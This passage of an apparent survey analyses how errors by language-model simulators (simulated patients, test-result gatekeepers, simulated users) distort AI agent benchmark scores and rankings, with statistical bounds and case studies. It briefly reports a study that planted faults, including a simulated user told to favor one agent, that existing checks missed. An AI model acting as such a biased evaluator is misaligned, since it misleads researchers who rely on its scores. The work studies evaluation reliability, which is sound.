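The benchmark's other results show how serious this problem is. A separate experiment on turn limits includes a run of five of the eight agents under what appear to be the same conditions as in the table, with the same default patient, judge and limit. Claude Opus 5 scored 34% in that run, compared with 24% in the table, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 20%, up from 8%. The other three agents' scores differed by two percentage points or less. The paper doesn't explain the differences.

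With the default patient, those five agents averaged 20.4% in the table's run and 24.8% in the other run. They averaged 25.0% with the ten other patients, so the default patient's apparent effect nearly disappears in the other run. A researcher who had seen only the table's run would have attributed the difference to GPT-5.4-mini, which may not have caused it.

Chance alone could explain much of the movement in the table. If an agent has the same probability *p* of passing each of *n* tasks, the standard deviation of its score over repeated runs is

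√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If an agent had a 30% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, chance alone would give its score a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points. The real figure is probably lower, because an agent will pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time. Across the eleven patients, the standard deviation of each agent's score was between 2 and 5 points. The scores are therefore compatible with either a moderate simulator effect or almost none.

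To separate the two, researchers would have to run each agent several times with each patient. If scores vary as much between runs with the same patient as between runs with different patients, there is no evidence that the choice of patient matters. More tasks would also help, and with 333 the 6.5 points would fall to 2.5.

The benchmark's test of different judges has less of this problem because the researchers rescored saved conversations instead of generating new ones. Even so, rescoring with the original judge changed individual scores by up to four points, or two tasks.

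The patient model can change the score without changing any diagnosis, because the scoring rule credits an agent for a topic only if the agent asks about it. Information that the patient volunteers doesn't count. Suppose a talkative patient mentions her long flight in her first answer. A sensible agent won't ask whether she has traveled recently, and it will fail the task if travel is a required topic. *KlinikeBench* reports only the strict score for each patient model, so its results can't show whether diagnostic accuracy varied less than that score.

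### Agents that share a model with the simulator

A replacement simulator could also favor agents built on the same language model. Zhu and colleagues' 32B agent and gatekeeper shared a model, which is one possible reason that agent did better with simulated results than with real ones.

*EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models handle people's emotions, found this kind of bias. Each of its two simulators gave its own model a higher score. Without those models, the simulators' rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.93).

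The *KlinikeBench* scores show no such pattern. The four models that served as both agent and patient scored, on average, 0.7 points lower with themselves as the patient than with the other ten patients. One reason may be that a separate model does the judging, so the patient can help an agent only through what it says. But four agents and 50 tasks are too few to rule out a bias of several points.

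Researchers can guard against the problem by reporting a ranking with and without the agents that share a model with the simulator. This requires no further testing once they have the scores.

### Two exam rooms that didn't exist

Average scores don't show how a new simulator causes an agent to fail. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced individual failures in *OCCUBENCH*, a benchmark that covers 100 kinds of professional work. A language model simulates the workplace by answering the agent's tool calls. The team built the tasks with Gemini Flash as the simulator and later replaced it with Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.2.

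In one emergency department task, the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to discharge a patient from Exam Room 2, move a feverish patient from the waiting room into that room, and start the sepsis protocol. Gemini Flash listed two rooms, both occupied. The agent discharged the first patient, moved the second into Room 2, and passed.

GPT-5.2 listed four rooms. Rooms 3 and 4 were empty, and neither was in the task's specification. The agent again discharged the first patient but put the second in Room 3. It failed because the grading rules required the second patient to go in the room the first had vacated.

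Hu and colleagues consider the agent's strategy correct and blame the simulator. The invented rooms did create the opportunity for the mistake, because the original department had no other room available. Putting a patient with suspected sepsis in the nearest empty room is also clinically reasonable. However, the instructions asked for the vacated room. The replacement simulator made the task harder, but an agent that followed the instructions exactly would have passed with either one.

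A second traced failure, from a technical support task, is less convincing. GPT-5.2 left a database specialist out of a staff list, and the agent assigned an urgent problem to the wrong person. But the printed transcripts show that the agent made different requests in the two runs. It asked for staff at tier 2 and above when Gemini Flash was the simulator, but only for tier 3 and above when GPT-5.2 was. The missing specialist was at tier 2, so the agent's narrower request may have caused the omission, and GPT-5.2 may have answered it correctly. The researchers could check by replaying the request for tier 2 and above with GPT-5.2 as the simulator.

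Replacing the simulator changed the scores substantially. Eight agents completed an average of 67.9% of tasks when Gemini Flash was the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents with every simulator, so a model's skill at a task is a poor predictor of how well it can simulate one.

Part of the drop comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. They used Gemini Flash as the simulator during construction and removed any task that agents never solved. Some of the remaining tasks may depend on details that Gemini Flash usually supplies and other models don't. Hu and colleagues recommend rechecking that tasks are solvable whenever the simulator changes. A diagnostic benchmark would need the same check, because no agent can properly diagnose the woman's embolism if the new simulator reports that her lung scan is clear.

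The rankings changed much less. Of the 28 pairs among the eight agents, 24 kept their order when Qwen 3.5 Plus replaced Gemini Flash. Hu and colleagues say the four reversals involved mid-ranked agents with small gaps between them, but one reversed pair, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7, had been ten points apart.

As the simulator, GPT-5.2 invented rooms and cut the average score by more than half. Even so, 21 of the 28 pairs kept the order they had with Gemini Flash, while six reversed and one tied. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that a simulator's answers are accurate. If errors make the tasks harder for all the agents, every score can be wrong while the order stays much the same.

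A stable score can be just as misleading, as with HindAudit's 14B agent, which hardly used its test results. Before researchers conclude that an agent's accuracy doesn't depend on the simulator, they should check that the agent does worse when it gets no test results.

### People in the patient's place

Replacing one language model with another may not reveal errors that both make. If the source case leaves out a symptom, two models given the same instructions for playing the patient may both deny having it. A person playing the patient provides a more independent comparison, but if they work from the same case, they have to fill the same gaps.

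In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of replacement. They studied outpatient referral in China, where patients go straight to a hospital and must choose the right department. The agent questions the patient and recommends a department, so its score measures referral, not diagnosis. The cases come from 860 medical records.

Three physicians played patients, and the researchers compared their conversations with those of several language models on four measures. GPT-4o was closest to the physicians on all four, so the researchers used it as the simulator in the main experiments. They then repeated some of the evaluation with DeepSeek-Chat as the patient. They report that the agents' performance trends remained "largely consistent" and conclude that the evaluation is reliable.

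The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The trends show how accuracy changes as the agent asks more questions, so they could look alike even if every agent scored five points higher with one patient than with the other. Choosing GPT-4o because its conversations resembled the physicians' is sensible, but similar conversations can still contain different facts.

*EIBench* compared its rankings with people's preferences. Annotators talked to two anonymous models in the same scenario and chose the better one. After the researchers removed each simulator's own model, the annotators' ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with one simulator's ranking and 0.70 with the other's. The two simulators' rankings correlated more strongly with each other (0.93). The simulators may have shared some errors that comparing them couldn't reveal, although the annotators also judged the conversations by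 their own standards.

Having people play the patients can also test whether an agent has merely adapted to the simulator it was trained on. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. They decided turn by turn whether the agent had built enough rapport and asked specific enough questions to be told the most important facts, such as how the patient had responded to earlier treatment.

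The researchers compared an agent trained in simulation with the model it started from. Independent evaluators gave the trained agent's transcript the higher overall rating in 46 of the 60 scenarios (76.7%, interval 64.0% to 86.6%). The psychiatrists who had played the patients also rated it higher on the four items they scored (3.18 compared with 2.63). So at least some of what the agent learned from simulated patients also worked with people, although these ratings measure clinical skill, not diagnostic accuracy.

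A similar test of DiagAgent that replaced DiagGym with another source of test results would show how much of the agent's end-to-end lead depends on the simulator it trained with.

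## How simulator errors change a reported accuracy

If a simulator gets 2% of its answers wrong, a diagnostic agent's accuracy could change by more than two points, because an encounter contains many answers. It could also barely change, because most wrong answers don't affect the diagnosis.

A simulator error changes the score only if the agent uses the incorrect finding and that finding changes its final diagnosis from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose the simulator reports a D-dimer of 300 for the invented woman with the pulmonary embolism, when her real value is 2,300. An agent that has already seen the clot on her CT scan will ignore the result, but one still deciding whether to order the scan may skip it and diagnose pleurisy.

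### The largest possible change

Let *A* be the agent's true accuracy, meaning the accuracy it would have if every finding it received were correct. The accuracy that the benchmark reports is then

observed accuracy = *A* − *L* + *G*,

where *L* is the share of encounters that errors turned from right to wrong, and *G* is the share that they turned from wrong to right. An agent can lose marks through *L* without making a mistake, as when a simulated patient portrays a more severe depression than the answer key lists.

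An encounter without an error can't contribute to *L* or *G*. If *E* is the share of encounters that contain at least one error, then

|observed accuracy − *A*| ≤ *L* + *G* ≤ *E*.

If a benchmark reports 80% accuracy and a tenth of its encounters contain an error, the true accuracy is between 70% and 90%. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so all these figures are averages over many runs.

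The bound is of little use for synthetic findings, which have no correct value. In the encounter printed in SDBench, 12 of the 21 answers were synthetic. If an auditor counted every synthetic answer as a possible error, nearly every encounter would contain a possible error and *E* would be close to 100%.

Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, prove a bound that covers this case. Their benchmark has nothing to do with medicine. An AI agent manages two simulated workers in Cairo who build desk lamps, and a language model simulates the workers, the shops and the traffic. For a score between 0 and 1, their bound is

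|observed accuracy − *A*| ≤ the sum over all requests of the average of *ε*,

where *ε* is the distance between the simulator's probabilities for an answer and the real ones. If half of comparable patients have a clot on the leg scan and the simulator reports one in 95% of cases, *ε* is 0.45. If the agent orders that scan in a fifth of its encounters and every other answer is faithful, the scan can change its accuracy by at most 0.2 × 0.45, or nine points.

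In the proof, a real and a simulated encounter run side by side and stay identical for as long as possible. They separate with probability *ε* at each request, so the chance that they ever separate is at most the sum of these probabilities. *ε* is averaged over the situations that the agent being tested reaches, so a simulator can be accurate enough for one agent and not for another. Ahmed and Khalil didn't estimate *ε*, so their bound gives no numerical limit on how much simulator errors changed their own scores.

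### From errors per answer to errors per encounter

Most audits report errors per answer. If each answer has a probability *p* of being wrong and errors are independent, the share of encounters with at least one error in *n* answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this to the physicians' review of SDBench's gatekeeper, in which they flagged 8 of 508 responses. The outer columns use the ends of the 95% interval.

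| Requests per encounter | At 0.7% per answer | At 1.6% (8 of 508) | At 3.1% per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 15% | 27% |
| 20 | 13% | 27% | 47% |

Nori and colleagues' physicians averaged about 14 questions and tests per case, which gives 20% at the observed rate.

Errors probably aren't independent. If they cluster in a few badly written cases, fewer encounters contain an error than if they were independent. Under any pattern, the share of encounters with an error can't exceed the number of requests times the error rate per request (*n* × *p*), which is 16% for 10 requests and 31% for 20.

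These percentages are worst-case bounds on the change in accuracy. For the flagged responses to shift SDBench's scores by 27 points, the result of every affected encounter would have to change in the same direction. That is very unlikely, since the physicians concluded that none of the eight responses leaked the diagnosis. In a more plausible hypothetical case, 27% of encounters contain an error, the agent uses the wrong finding in a third of those, and a quarter of the wrong findings it uses change the result. The score would then change by about two points at most. The bound covers only the errors the reviewers were looking for, so any effect from bias in the synthetic findings would be additional.

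A study outside medicine shows how much the later steps matter. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulated user takes an assistant through a series of steps. Of 500 workflows, 137 failed with a plain simulator and 34 with an improved one. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so simulator errors were enough to cut the measured success rate from 93% to 73%. In half of the plain simulator's deviations, it lost track of the goal, for example by skipping a step, which leads almost directly to failure.

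Simulator errors don't always change reported results much. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, a company's evaluation of its own personal assistant, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) checked 1,910 exchanges with their simulated user and found that 11% of its decisions were wrong. Leaving out every affected run changed no reported rate by more than two points.

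Diagnosis is probably somewhere in between. Agents usually gather more findings than they need, so one wrong answer from the simulator often doesn't change the diagnosis, but a wrong biopsy report can.

### Random errors and typicalization

The direction of the change depends on the kind of error. Suppose 30% of an agent's patients have a certain disease, and the agent relies on one test. The test is positive in 90% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 95% of the others (its specificity). The positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a positive result is in patients with the disease, is

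0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

The odds of disease before the test are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. A positive result multiplies them by 18 to give 7.7, which is a probability of 0.89.

Now suppose the simulator reverses 5% of the results at random. The test is then positive in

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%

of patients with the disease and in

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of the others. The false positives have almost doubled, so the likelihood ratio is halved to about 9, and the probability after a positive result falls to 0.80. The agent doesn't know this. It will still treat a positive result as 89% certain, and it may stop testing too early.

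Typicalization has the opposite effect. Suppose the simulator turns 60% of the atypical results into typical ones and reverses none at random. Some false negatives become true positives, and some false positives become true negatives. The table gives the results for an agent that diagnoses the disease whenever the test is positive.

| Results the agent receives | Positive with the disease | Positive without it | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a positive | Accuracy |
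|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.89 | 93.5% |
| 5% reversed at random | 86% | 9.5% | 9 | 0.80 | 89.2% |
| 60% of atypical results made typical | 96% | 2% | 48 | 0.95 | 97.4% |
| Both | 91.4% | 6.8% | 13 | 0.85 | 92.7% |

Random errors lower the accuracy because the agent is usually right, so most errors that change a diagnosis make a right one wrong. Results are reversed in 5% of encounters, and the diagnosis goes from right to wrong in 4.7% of all encounters and from wrong to right in 0.3%. Typicalization makes 3.9% of the results wrong, but each of those errors turns a wrong diagnosis into a right one, so the reported accuracy rises by 3.9 percentage points. This effect may be why one of Zhu and colleagues' agents did better with a gatekeeper's results than with real ones in 175 cases.

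When the simulator makes both kinds of error, 8.5% of the results are wrong, yet the reported accuracy is within a percentage point of the true accuracy. So if a benchmark's score barely changes after its simulator is corrected, the simulator may still have made many errors that canceled out, and they might not cancel for a different agent.

### When errors change the ranking

Many readers care less about an agent's exact accuracy than about which agent is better. The observed gap between two agents is

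true gap + (*G*₁ − *L*₁) − (*G*₂ − *L*₂),

so errors leave the gap alone if they have the same net effect on both agents. Random errors usually keep the order but narrow the gap. With two possible diagnoses and a share *e* of encounters in which an error reverses the result, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. At 5%, a ten-point lead becomes nine points.

Small differences in the net effect can still reorder agents with similar scores. Zhu and colleagues tested case descriptions written with hindsight, which raised six agents' scores by 4.9 to 8.6 points and reversed the order of one pair. Phi-4 scored 35.6% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 33.0% with the triage information, but they scored 40.5% and 41.2% with the descriptions. These errors came from the case descriptions, but simulator errors can reorder agents in the same way.

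A gatekeeper can produce larger differences because agents order different tests. Suppose each synthetic finding has a net one-in-100 chance of turning a wrong diagnosis into a right one. Agent 1 is actually right in 74% of cases and orders two unrecorded tests per case, while agent 2 is right in 70% and orders eight. The benchmark will report about 76% for agent 1 and 78% for agent 2. Agent 2 scores higher because it received more synthetic findings, even though the simulator treated both agents' requests the same way. This could matter in SDBench, where o3 probably received more synthetic findings than the physicians did.

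*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a real reversal caused by an error in the scoring rather than in the simulator. The study ran four agents through 4,320 customer-service episodes in which they had to update a shop's database. A scoring function reset the database to the reference solution and never restored it, so Chen's software compared the reference solution with itself and nearly every episode passed. Chen then replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database and scored them again.

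| Agent | Original success | Corrected success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

The error had turned 1,244 failures into successes and no successes into failures. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash benefited more than its two closest rivals because it had more failures that could be counted as successes, and correcting the error moved it from first place to third. A simulator whose findings all point to the right diagnosis would favor weaker agents in the same way.

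A simulator could also treat some agents better than others. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing checks would detect this. They told a simulated user to favor one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. They also planted nine other faults, such as a changed goal or approval of broken work. Three earlier sets of quality measures detected five or six of the ten faults, but none detected the favoritism.

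Zhou and colleagues' measures detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the measures. The favoritism slightly reduced agreement with a reference ranking based on real users' reactions. Diagnostic benchmarks rarely have such a ranking, but researchers could build one by running the agents on cases where every requested result is on record.

### Whether disclosures could explain MIRA's lead

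MIRA and the four board-certified physicians worked on the same 311 cases, so their results can be compared case by case. Only MIRA made the right diagnosis in 48 cases, and only the physician did in 18. MIRA therefore leads by 30 cases, or 9.6 percentage points.

The simulated patient disclosed earlier work-up in eight of MIRA's conversations and seven of the physicians'. Even if MIRA got all eight cases right only because of this, and the disclosures didn't help the physicians at all, MIRA would still lead by 22 cases, or 7.1 points, without them. If the physicians had been wrong in all eight cases, MIRA alone would be right in 40 cases and the physicians alone in 18 (exact McNemar test, *p* = 0.005). If the physicians had been right in all eight, the counts would be 48 and 26 (*p* = 0.014).

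The results by disease in Kather's supplement are even more convincing. In the five diseases without disclosures, which make up 200 of the 311 cases, MIRA was right and the physicians wrong in 31 cases, and the reverse was true in nine. MIRA therefore led by 11 points in these diseases, more than in the full set.

Another simulator error could explain MIRA's whole lead only if it gave MIRA a net gain of 30 cases. False denials of unrecorded symptoms could be common enough to do this, but both sides questioned the same patient agent, so the denials would have to lower the physicians' accuracy much more than MIRA's. If the study had used a gatekeeper instead of replay, the comparison would be much less reliable, because the physicians ordered more unrecorded scans than MIRA and would have received more invented reports.

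### Rerunning encounters with corrected findings

The most direct way to measure the effect of an error is to correct it and rerun the rest of the encounter. For the woman's false D-dimer, the auditor copies the encounter up to that answer, replaces 300 with 2,300, and lets the agent continue to a diagnosis. The auditor also reruns the encounter with the false value unchanged, because the agent might reach a different diagnosis even without the correction. After several runs of each version, the difference in accuracy between them is the effect of the error.

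The agent must be run again because its later requests depend on the wrong answer. Chen could correct old records without rerunning the agents only because the error occurred after they had finished.

For a synthetic finding, the auditor can run the encounter with each possible result and weight them by how common they are in real patients. Suppose the agent diagnoses the woman's embolism in 95% of runs when the leg scan shows a clot and in 70% when it doesn't. If the simulator reports a clot 95% of the time and the real rate is 50%, the simulator raises her expected score by

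(0.95 − 0.50) × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.11,

or 11 points. The first factor measures the simulator's bias and the second how much the agent relies on the scan. If either is zero, the finding does no harm to the score. The real rate is often uncertain, so an auditor could repeat the calculation with 30% and 70%, which need no new runs. The effect would be 16 points at 30% and six at 70%.

Researchers can also add errors on purpose, as Zhou and colleagues did. They ran two versions of each source session, one with the ordinary simulated user and one with the altered user, using the same opening request, files and agent. Researchers could do the same in a diagnostic benchmark by instructing the gatekeeper to make every synthetic finding typical of the disease. If the agents' scores hardly changed, moderate typicalization would be a minor concern for those agents, provided they use the test results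 at all.

### Rescoring encounters already run

Reruns cost money, so researchers often start by excluding the encounters with errors, as Olieslagers and colleagues did. This is a useful quick check, but it can raise the score even if the errors had no effect, because it tends to remove long encounters, which have more chances for an error and are probably harder.

It is safer to keep the affected encounters and calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy. *AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents from stored records, does this for records whose outcome can't be established. It counts them all as failures for the lower bound and all as successes for the upper bound, which requires no assumption about why they are unresolved.

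Suppose an agent is right in 240 of 300 encounters, for a reported accuracy of 80%. Auditors find simulator errors in 30 of the encounters, and the agent was right in 27 of those. Excluding the 30 lowers its accuracy slightly, to 213 of 270, or 78.9%, but the errors could have raised the reported accuracy by much more than this difference. Without them, the agent's accuracy could have been anywhere from 71% (213 of 300), if it had failed all 30 encounters, to 81% (243 of 300), if it had been right in all 30.

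Auditors can also score encounters separately by how much the agent relied on synthetic findings. In SDBench, the gatekeeper's hidden labels make these findings easy to identify. Auditors can then measure reliance by deleting them from the transcript and asking the agent for a diagnosis from what remains. This is a better measure than the number of synthetic findings in each encounter, because an invented biopsy result matters more than an invented job.

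An agent might be right in 90% of the encounters where its diagnosis stays the same after the synthetic findings are deleted, and in 85% of the encounters where its diagnosis changes. The synthetic findings don't necessarily explain this difference. Agents order more tests when a case is hard, so the second group probably contains harder cases. Comparing different runs of the same case would remove most of this problem.

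### The trial-by-trial audit in *Memphis*

For each trial of Ahmed and Khalil's lamp-building task, a separate instance of Claude Opus 5.5 read all of the simulator's inputs and outputs and listed the errors. It estimated the probability that each error had changed the number of lamps delivered. It also estimated how many lamps could have been delivered without the errors, giving a range and an expected count.

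In the final round, the audits found seven of ten trials fair and two mostly fair, meaning that an error was unlikely to have changed the count. In the tenth trial, an error plausibly did change it. The simulator's facts file allowed a technician to wire another batch of lights, but the simulated technician refused three times. The agent then gave up a planned search for lamp stands and delivered seven lamps. The auditor estimated about a 45% chance that the refusals had lowered the count, and put the fair range at seven to 11 lamps.

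On average, the expected count was 0.30 lamps above the actual count when the agent had a page of hints and 0.19 above when it did not. The agent delivered 9.2 lamps per trial with the hints and 1.0 without, so the lamps it seems to have lost to the errors equal about 3% of its score with the hints and about 19% without.

The same method would work for diagnosis. Suppose an agent is right in 80 of 100 encounters. The auditor finds ten correct diagnoses that each have a 30% chance of being due to an error, and five wrong ones that each have a 20% chance. The expected number of correct diagnoses without errors is

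80 − 10 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.20 = 78.

The probabilities are the weak point because they are only a language model's estimates. A human reviewer checked four of the *Memphis* audits and agreed with the verdict in three. Those four audits contained 19 findings, of which the reviewer judged 13 correct and five not to be errors at all. The remaining finding was the technician's refusal. The reviewer accepted it as an error but called the 45% estimate speculative, since extra lights would still have needed stands and assembly. Reruns from the point of the refusal could have tested that estimate.

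The audits also missed an error that affected every trial. In the real project on which the task is based, technicians and shops missed three of five promised times. In the simulation, the technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 promises, because the facts file left out the possibility of lateness. Each technician had followed the file, so the auditors had nothing to flag. Ahmed and Khalil found the problem only by comparing rates across trials.

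They then estimated the effect of the technicians' punctuality by adding delays to the timelines of the five trials with hints. If late technicians took 30 to 60 minutes longer, the agent would lose only 0.04 lamps per trial, because it had usually ordered the wiring days ahead. It would lose 1.2 to 2.3 lamps per trial with two-hour delays on the day of collection. A gatekeeper that reports too many leg clots would pass a case-by-case audit for the same reason as the punctual technicians.
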